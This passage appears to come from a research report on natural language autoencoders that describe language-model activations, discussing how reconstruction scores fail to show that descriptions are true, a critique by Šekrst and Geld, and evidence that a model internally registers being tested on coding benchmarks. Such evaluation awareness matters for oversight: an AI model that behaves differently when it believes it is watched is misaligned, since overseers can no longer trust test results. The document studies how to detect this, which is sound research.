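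The second NLA reconstructed the activations almost as well, even though its summaries got almost everything wrong. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word contributes a lot to the reconstruction. An NLA that started only from the summaries' final paragraphs, which describe the last word, still reached an FVE of 0.67. False statements may also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn to use.

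Training did remove some nonsense. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the verbalizer stopped producing it within 100 training steps. A sentence that is always the same carries no information about the activation. But training also lowered the accuracy of the normal NLA from 21% to 7.6%. The model and training set were small, and Anthropic's NLA was much more accurate, so these rates probably don't apply to larger models. The comparison still shows that a good reconstruction does not establish that a description is true.

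### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is built into the method. They imagine a description that combines examples of words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with an explanation that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The examples alone may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. The explanation is supposed to describe what the activation does, but it improves the score only if it moves ĥ closer to h. A different explanation, such as that the model was estimating the reader's social class, might have scored just as well.

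Training rewards chain of thought for leading to a correct answer, and it rewards descriptions of activations for allowing the activations to be reconstructed closely. Neither reward measures whether the text accurately describes the computation, but readers may trust the text because it is fluent.

In defence of NLAs, removing a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Šekrst and Geld answer that these claims were about the text, not the model's processing. False claims on a related subject also helped more than unrelated ones, as we would expect if the score measured closeness rather than truth.

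Their objection to the score is right. FVE measures what this report calls coverage, and high coverage does not make an explanation causally faithful. SAEs have the same limitation, since their reconstruction error would be unchanged if every feature had the wrong label. But an SAE feature is a fixed function of the activation that researchers can ablate on its own, whereas nobody can say which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a particular sentence.

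The objection is weaker against Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' use of NLAs, since they treat descriptions as hypotheses and look for independent evidence. Šekrst and Geld accept this and suggest making the practice routine. Researchers could edit a description's claim about processing and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives the claim no support. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. Šekrst and Geld also recommend that researchers report claims about processing separately from the part of the description that identifies the activation, and publish the error rate for claims that can be checked.

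Independent evidence is hardest to find for the claims that matter most to safety, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. According to Anthropic, descriptions indicated this belief on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, although the model had not expressed it there, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the measure rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic.

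Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond the same way. The low rates on real conversations don't rule this out, because most real prompts look natural. A better test would use genuine requests that look like exam questions. If the descriptions mentioned testing as often for these as for a benchmark, the state would probably represent the prompt's format and not a belief about its purpose.
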